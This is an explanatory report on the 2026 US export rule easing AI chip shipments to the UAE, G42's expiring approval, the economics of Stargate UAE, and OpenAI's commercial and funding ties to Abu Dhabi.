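BIS expected the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, and $950 in paperwork. But the rule is valuable to G42 because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and BIS had taken six months to approve G42's first one.

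### Who is on the list

BIS put the approved recipients in a new supplement to the export regulations, Supplement No. 8.

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
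| MGX | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No | |
| Other state-owned companies, and everyone else | No | No | |

The American companies got better terms than G42. Their approval has no end date, covers their subsidiaries automatically, and includes STA, which BIS said would help them import equipment such as thermal imaging cameras to guard data centers.

G42's approval covers only the companies named, and Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centers, is not among them. This should not matter as long as Khazna provides only the building. If Khazna took delivery of the chips in its own name, or ran them, the supplier would probably need a licence.

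The list includes ministries, but their approval does not extend to the state-owned companies they oversee or to government contractors. The oil company ADNOC therefore cannot get chips by calling itself part of the state, and G42 could not use its government work to get around the April deadline.

MGX is the only state-backed company that BIS singled out. It still needs licences, but BIS promised to look favourably on applications "involving" MGX, a term broad enough to include chips that MGX pays for and another company receives. Senator Warren attacked the sentence about MGX because of its dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

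Other companies can apply to join the list, and so can UAE subsidiaries of other American companies, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but BIS did not state a role for them in these decisions.

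BIS also left out two terms from earlier negotiations. It set no limit on the number of chips, omitting both the 35,000 approved for G42 in November 2025 and the reported quota of 500,000 a year. It also did not make the exemption conditional on Emirati investment in American data centers. BIS wrote that the new access was "consistent with" the May 2025 agreement and would not compromise the building of data centers in the United States, but it included no mechanism to ensure either. If the UAE fell behind on its matching promise, everyone on the list could keep receiving chips until BIS changed it.

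### Following a shipment to Stargate UAE

A supplier can send a rack of GB300 chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence only if the "ultimate consignee", the party that receives the rack in the UAE, and all the "end users", the parties that use it, are on the list. A bank that finances the rack or a freight company that carries it does not have to be listed.

| Who receives the rack, and for whom | Before 10 July 2026 | Now | After 6 April 2027, if G42's status lapses |
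|---|---|---|---|
| G42, for its own cloud | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| G42, for OpenAI | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Oracle, for OpenAI | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| OpenAI, for itself | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| G42, for a state-owned company that will run it | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Before July 2026, a rack for G42 counted towards the 35,000 chips in its approval and came with security and reporting conditions. Now the supplier can ship the rack after checking that G42 is on the list and that nobody off the list will use it. Skadden notes that the supplier must also screen for sanctions and forbidden uses and keep records.

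Oracle had reportedly received licences by October 2025, but it would have needed more for any chips they did not cover. It can now send as many chips as it likes to a hall that it runs for OpenAI. OpenAI had received none of the known licences, but since July it has been able to equip Stargate UAE directly, if it can pay for the machines.

The partners can also rearrange their roles more easily, because G42 can now buy racks and pass them to Oracle, or the reverse, without asking BIS for permission.

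The "all end users" condition probably does not cover people or companies that only use the chips over the internet, such as a student using ChatGPT or an Emirati bank using G42's cloud. They never receive the chips, and BIS does not treat renting computing time over the internet as an export. The condition would apply to a customer that took over the racks and ran them itself.

Chinese companies still cannot buy directly. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued six weeks before the UAE rule, confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it is located. A Chinese company's branch in Dubai therefore did not benefit from the UAE's new status. The November 2026 rule then added the limit on renting computing power to Chinese customers.

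### The deadline of 6 April 2027

G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Some legal commentary gives the date as 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule was published on 14 July, but the official text gives 6 April twice.

BIS described the deadline in two ways, and the difference could matter a great deal to G42. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. The regulation itself does not mention becoming a U.S. company and provides only that the approval "shall automatically expire" unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

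Read together, these leave G42 with several ways to stay on the list:

- It could become a "U.S. company" and have BIS confirm its status.
- It could remain Emirati and apply like any other company.
- BIS could extend the approval without asking for anything, since the regulation allows it to do so by notice.
- One of the eight American companies could buy control of G42. G42 would then be a subsidiary of a company on the list, and should be covered by that company's approval, which doesn't expire.

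If G42 applies, it should do so by about 2 March. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, and BIS then has another five to notify the company and start amending the list.

BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean companies with their headquarters in the United States, but that is the law firm's reading and the phrase could mean other things:

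- **Incorporation.** G42 could set up a parent company in Delaware within days, and Sheikh Tahnoon could go on controlling it exactly as before.
- **Headquarters.** G42 would have to move its senior management, or at least its official seat. The owners could stay the same.
- **Ownership.** Americans would have to hold a majority of the shares, and could then choose the board.

The main American worry is that the UAE's national security adviser controls the company that holds the chips, and only a change of ownership would do much to ease it.

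The November 2026 rule may indicate how BIS would decide. It added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying recipients with American headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster, these include companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. If BIS applied the same test to G42, the company could keep its offices in Abu Dhabi as long as its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States. A new parent with a Delaware address would not be enough if it had an Emirati owner, because the ultimate parent would still be in the UAE.

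BIS (2026) did not mention the UAE or G42 when it announced the November rule, and it has not publicly explained the phrase since.

### Selling G42 to Americans

G42 was already considering selling some of its shares to American investors when the rule came out, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed on 15 July by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Such a sale would not necessarily change who controls G42. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes, and BIS evidently did not think this made G42 American.

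According to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips.

Bloomberg's anonymous sources described two possible structures: an American majority shareholder or a new company established in the United States. G42 had made no final decision. A G42 representative told Bloomberg that the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions. As of early December 2026, no deal had been announced.

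The new American company could be the easier option for the Emiratis, because G42 could move only its chips and cloud contracts into it and keep the rest. G42 also works in areas such as health care, and the US government has no obvious reason to care who owns those businesses. The new company would still need its own place on the list, because BIS approved G42 and Core42 by name.

Selling a majority of the whole group would raise more money, which could help G42 pay for chips. Epoch AI estimates from its cost model that the servers and networking for the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost about $21 billion. The two Bloomberg reports may therefore describe the same plan, in which G42 sells shares to get both the money for chips and permission to buy them.

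G42 would join the list automatically only if one of the eight companies named by BIS owned it. Apart from OpenAI and Oracle, nearly all of them compete with OpenAI in AI, so if Microsoft or Google bought control, a rival would own OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi. A financial investor like Silver Lake would avoid that conflict, but BIS would have to accept that the purchase had made G42 American.

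TNW argues that G42 has made repeated concessions, first removing Huawei's equipment and then agreeing to let Washington monitor its clusters, and that each won only a temporary permission. It overstates the security of American ownership when it says the option attracts G42 as the only arrangement that never needs renewing. BIS can take an American company off the list as easily as it added it, and it issued the July rule without asking for public comment. American owners would remove the fixed end date and make it politically harder for BIS to cut G42 off, but they could not guarantee a supply of chips.

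G42's owners also have reasons to refuse to sell control. The company is central to the UAE's plan to become an AI power, and a sale would leave Abu Dhabi paying for much of an industry that Americans run. Since BIS can extend the approval by notice, Sheikh Tahnoon may prefer to ask the White House for more time, which seems to have worked for him before.

### What OpenAI would lose if G42's status lapsed

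OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals don't depend on G42's. If G42's approval lapsed, the harm to Stargate UAE would depend on who buys the chips, which the partners have not disclosed.

If Oracle or OpenAI buys the racks, very little would change. G42 would keep providing buildings and power, and the racks would still arrive without a licence. G42's own cloud business would suffer much more, because it would again need a licence for each purchase.

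If G42 buys them, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the effect differs between the first phase and the rest. Chips that reach G42 before 6 April can stay in use, because the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers, not to running machines that are already there. The first 200 megawatts could therefore be safe. They need about 100,000 chips. If G42 has received only the 35,000 that BIS approved in 2025, it has four months to import the other 65,000:

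- 65,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 900 racks
- 900 racks ÷ 17 weeks ≈ 53 racks a week

Whether G42 can get that many chips depends on how quickly Nvidia can supply them and crews can install them. G42 may already be well ahead, because it has been free to import more since July.

The remaining 800 megawatts are more exposed. They would need about 400,000 GB300 chips, and no buildings for them are likely to be ready by April. G42 could import the chips early and store them, but they would cost $21 billion and, if they last five years, lose about $4 billion in value for each year in storage. Nvidia would also be selling faster chips by then.

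G42 would then have to apply for licences for these later phases, as it did in 2025. The Trump administration might well grant them, since it has already approved G42 once, but it could attach new conditions or use the applications as leverage. A future administration could refuse. G42 would also need permission to import replacement chips for machines already in Abu Dhabi, or to transfer to another company any racks that OpenAI no longer wanted.

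The partners could get around a lapse fairly simply by having Oracle or OpenAI take over the purchases. The difficulty is that the two American companies would have to supply or borrow the $21 billion, though they might not have to raise all of it. The list restricts who receives and uses the chips, not who pays for them, so an Emirati investor could perhaps finance racks that Oracle receives and OpenAI uses. BIS would want to be sure that the investor was not the cluster's real owner.

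A lapse is therefore unlikely to stop OpenAI from using the campus, but it could slow the later phases while the partners rewrite their contracts. It would also give G42 less reason to build those phases, because without reliable access to chips G42 would be mainly a landlord.

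## What OpenAI has committed to, and who else will use the campus

If G42 ends up mainly as a landlord, its income will depend on its tenants' contracts. The partners announced few terms for OpenAI's. The table draws on OpenAI's launch statement and the joint statement from SoftBank Group, both from May 2025.

| Term | What the partners announced |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts first |
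| Start | 2026, for the first 200 megawatts |
| Length of the contract | No figure |
| Price | No figure |
| Whom OpenAI pays | Not stated |
| Who owns the chips | Not stated; Epoch AI thinks G42 |
| What OpenAI owes if it leaves early | Not stated |

Even the gigawatt may not be a firm order. Cisco, which joined the project through a memorandum of understanding, described the gigawatt as a "target capacity", according to IEEE ComSoc. Such memorandums usually don't commit anyone to spending money.

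More details may emerge if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because it would then have to describe its most important contracts. But it has postponed its listing until at least 2027, according to *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

### What the rent might be

OpenAI's lease with Oracle in the United States gives an idea of the price. ABI Research's *Oracle’s US$30 Billion OpenAI Contract* describes a lease of 4.5 gigawatts for about $30 billion a year, starting in Oracle's 2028 fiscal year. At the same rate, Abu Dhabi would cost:

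- $30 billion ÷ 4.5 ≈ $6.7 billion a year for the full gigawatt
- $6.7 billion ÷ 5 ≈ $1.3 billion a year for the first 200 megawatts

If the 4.5 gigawatts include cooling and losses, the price per gigawatt of IT power rises to between $8 billion and $9.3 billion, and the first phase would cost up to $1.9 billion a year.

At these rates, the owners would need four to six years to recover the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI expects the cluster to cost, not counting the cost of electricity and staff. The chips may last only about five years, so the American price would leave little or no profit. G42 might still accept that price, or a lower one, to keep a famous tenant.

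### Whom OpenAI would pay

OpenAI could be dealing with G42 directly or through Oracle. Three arrangements are plausible, and they differ in who loses money if OpenAI leaves:

- OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, which buys the chips and rents the halls from G42. Oracle would then have to find another customer for the machines.
- OpenAI rents computing power from G42, which owns the chips, and Oracle helps to run them. G42 would bear the loss, though it could use the chips for its own cloud.
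- OpenAI buys the chips and rents only the halls. Most of the loss would then be its own.

The second arrangement fits Epoch AI's view that G42 probably owns the chips. Oracle's finances also make it more likely. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Oracle had about $117 billion of debt in a Bloomberg index of American corporate bonds and planned to raise another $40 billion in debt and equity over the following fiscal year. Servers and networking for the last 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE would cost about $21 billion, or about half of the planned $40 billion. The main argument against the second arrangement is that G42's permission to import chips expires in April 2027, while Oracle's has no end date.

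### Abu Dhabi beside the American sites

By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

| | Capacity | Compared with the 10 GW | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| American contracts | 10 GW | 100% | Signed by April 2026 |
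| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 12% | 42% delivered by June 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 10% | Under construction |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 2% | Due in 2026 |

Oracle has delivered about 500 megawatts at Abilene, two and a half times the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI therefore depends much less on Abu Dhabi than G42 depends on OpenAI.

Abilene also shows how easily expansion plans can change. ABI Research described a plan to enlarge the site to around 2 gigawatts. Oracle then decided against taking additional capacity there, and by March 2026 Microsoft was in advanced talks to lease hundreds of megawatts, according to *Microsoft in Talks to Lease Large Texas Data Center Site* (Gardizy and Kruppa, 2026). If OpenAI decides it needs less capacity at Stargate UAE and another American company wants it, the last 800 megawatts could go to that company instead.

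The Stargate name doesn't settle who pays, either. Bloomberg says it has become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

### What the computers are for

In their joint statement, the partners promised that the cluster would provide "low latency inferencing", or quick answers to users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said every Emirati government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. UAE Preferred, a website that follows the project, describes the cluster as dedicated to American companies. These descriptions are compatible if OpenAI runs the machines and Emirati ministries are among its customers.

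But the UAE alone would struggle to use a gigawatt. It has roughly 11 million residents, so the first phase would have one GB300 chip for every 110 of them and the full gigawatt one for every 22. By comparison, Oracle separately announced a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for its own Abu Dhabi cloud region, to serve banks, hospitals, airlines and the emirate's plan for an "AI-native government" by 2027. That is about 4% of the chips the first phase of Stargate UAE needs, and less than 1% of what the full gigawatt needs.

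Most of the capacity would therefore have to serve people abroad or train models. This helps explain OpenAI's claim that the site could reach half the world's population, since India alone has over a hundred times as many people as the UAE. But living within 2,000 miles of the site doesn't mean that people will use the service or pay enough to cover the rent.

The announcements didn't rule out training models at the campus, but OpenAI has less reason to do it there than in America, where it has far more capacity and doesn't face the threat of Iranian missiles. A sensible compromise would be to use the chips for smaller training runs and experiments at night, when fewer people in the region are using OpenAI's models.

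### The promise of ChatGPT "nationwide"

OpenAI also promised in May 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people there "the ability to access OpenAI's technology". The company didn't explain what would change for people who could already use ChatGPT.

Many outlets, including 10 Play in *UAE Makes ChatGPT Plus Subscription Free For All Residents*, took the promise to mean free subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Khaleej Times (2025) found that these reports cited no direct source and seemed to be based on that one sentence from OpenAI. Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) then reported that the agreement included no free individual subscriptions and that Plus still cost $20 a month.

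The version in IEEE ComSoc's post, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, is harder to dismiss because it attributes to OpenAI the statement that an "enhanced version of ChatGPT" would be free nationwide. Someone at OpenAI may have told the newspaper this, or its reporters may have interpreted the same sentence broadly. "Enhanced" could also have meant something other than Plus, such as a version adapted to the UAE.

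The cost makes free ChatGPT Plus for everyone unlikely. At the list price of $240 a year, subscriptions for 11 million people would be worth $2.6 billion a year, more than the likely rent on the first 200 megawatts. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't mention free subscriptions, and the company is very unlikely to have left out such a large gift.

OpenAI did not specify a product, time limit or agency in its promise to the UAE. It was much more specific when it did offer free subscriptions to a country. In 2026, it announced that Maltese citizens who complete a course on AI can have ChatGPT Plus free for one year. A government agency hands out the subscriptions.

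OpenAI's next big set of agreements in the UAE was for institutions, and the official account of them mentions no free subscriptions.

### The agreements of 2 November 2026

OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, after Altman met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed. Three of them involve Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. The official account, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), gives no prices.

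| OpenAI's partners | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | Help officials check applications against the rules |
| ADNOC and Inception42 | Use AI in the oil company's operations, investments and commercial decisions |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | Analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks |
| Inception42 | Bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and education over five years |

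Under the five-year agreement, OpenAI will supply models and engineers, and Inception42 will contribute its own AI work and consultants. Together they will sell to large Emirati organisations, so G42 can profit from demand for OpenAI's models as well as from the buildings.

The government project has gone furthest. Abu Dhabi is translating a set of policies and regulations into a form that software can read, and its first pilot, on food imports, is already in use. If a rule requires a recent health certificate for every shipment of meat, for example, the AI could check the certificate's date and report the result, along with the rule it applied. An official can then look up the rule and make the final decision. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the project also covers permits and certificates.

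Linking each result to a rule makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't prevent them. The AI could misread a certificate, or the translated rule could leave out an exception. Officials who check hundreds of applications a day may also start approving the AI's answers without reading them. The official account includes no error rates.

The pilot uses what Abu Dhabi calls OpenAI's "UAE inference residency", which means the model runs on chips inside the country, so officials don't have to send the contents of an application abroad. The ADNOC agreement also relies on computers in the UAE.

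Gulf News doesn't say which data centers these are. The pilot was running before anyone announced the opening of Stargate UAE, so OpenAI was probably using other machines, perhaps Microsoft's, Oracle's or Core42's. Part of the new cluster may have opened without an announcement, but checking food imports takes so little computing power that the pilot is poor evidence that it did. The pilot does show that OpenAI can serve the Emirati government without a gigawatt of its own data center capacity.

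### Emirati money for OpenAI's next round

While OpenAI was negotiating these sales, it was also asking Emirati funds for money.

| Date in 2026 | Size of the round | Value of OpenAI | Emirati part |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion, completed | $852 billion | |
| Early October | At least $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | Up to $10 billion under discussion |
| 31 October | $20 billion goal, $11 billion secured | | Likely to anchor the round |
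| 6 November | Up to $20 billion, in two parts | $1.25 trillion | Likely to be the largest investor, with billions |

The October talks included MGX and several other Emirati funds, which might form a group, according to 金融界. The American asset manager BlackRock was considering investing alongside them, as *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported. OpenAI had set the price before finding a lead investor, although investors usually propose the terms and then negotiate.

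Investors evidently resisted, and by the end of October OpenAI expected its first closing to fall short of the $20 billion goal, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). A week later, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that OpenAI had cut the round by at least a third and lowered its price. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing investing only several hundred million dollars. OpenAI still expected to finish the round within weeks.

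The Emirati group's early commitment would therefore help OpenAI attract other investors, much as OpenAI's early commitment helps the campus attract other users.

### Customer, supplier and investment

OpenAI now has three relationships with Abu Dhabi. It is the intended customer for G42's data centers, it supplies AI to the government and state companies, and Emirati state funds invest in it.

The case for this arrangement is that it gives each side a reason to make the others' projects work. An investor that also builds OpenAI's data centers is less likely to neglect them. OpenAI gets local customers for some of the computing capacity, and Abu Dhabi shares in the profits if its early support pays off. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, welcomes the November agreements and presents the emirate as proof that advanced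 technology and reliable government can strengthen each other.

The first objection is that OpenAI may pay some of its rent with money from Emirati investors. If Emirati funds invested $10 billion in OpenAI and it spent all of that on rent in Abu Dhabi, the money would cover the first phase for five to seven and a half years at the American rates. G42 could report a valuable tenant and OpenAI could report a major investor, even if few outside customers had paid for anything. The computers could still be useful, but the rent would be a poor measure of demand.

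The arrangement also concentrates Abu Dhabi's risk. If OpenAI ran into trouble, the emirate could lose a tenant, much of an investment and an important supplier to its government at the same time. It can reduce the supplier risk by keeping its machine-readable rules in a format that competing models can use.

Mubadala's agreement creates a narrower conflict of interest. Mubadala, which helped found MGX, will use OpenAI's models to look for investments and assess risks. A model made by OpenAI shouldn't be the main source of advice on whether to buy shares in OpenAI or one of its competitors.

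Critics in Washington may worry more about Abu Dhabi's influence over OpenAI. At November's price, $10 billion would buy about 0.8% of the company, far too little to control it. But OpenAI would find it harder to refuse a government request for users' data, or to leave the campus, if that government were also the largest investor in a round that was short of money. The risk would be lower if OpenAI could easily raise the money elsewhere, but the shrinking round suggests it can't at the price it wants.

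### The other 4 gigawatts

In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor. Google and Microsoft are the most plausible large tenants, because they run cloud services around the world. AMD and Qualcomm design chips, so they are more likely to be suppliers. Cerebras could be either, since it builds AI computers and sells time on them.

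The July 2026 export rule favours the same two companies, because both are on its list of approved recipients. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm are not, so they would need a licence to receive and run advanced AI chips in the UAE themselves.

Microsoft has the clearest plans to expand in the country, where Khazna is delivering 200 megawatts for it. It is uncertain whether any of this capacity is on the campus, and even all of it would fill only 5% of the remaining 4 gigawatts. A September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco as the project's American partners, but not Google or Microsoft. Either company could have a confidential lease, though G42 would have had good reason to publicise one while the war was making foreign investors nervous.

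G42 could use some of the space itself. In October 2026, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible Emirati export and linked the idea to the campus, according to EconoTimes. G42 would then need foreign customers for its own cloud, competing with the companies it hopes to have as tenants.

At the rates in OpenAI's American lease, customers for all 4 gigawatts would pay $27 billion to $37 billion a year. Few companies can spend that much on computing, and most of them are already building elsewhere. Spreading the data centers over several sites might help G42 attract some of them, because competitors could each have their own.

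OpenAI can help G42 by showing that a large American company can get its chips into Abu Dhabi, power them and keep them running safely, but it doesn't bring customers to its neighbours as a department store does in a shopping mall. G42 can't fully use OpenAI as an example until the first 200 megawatts are working.
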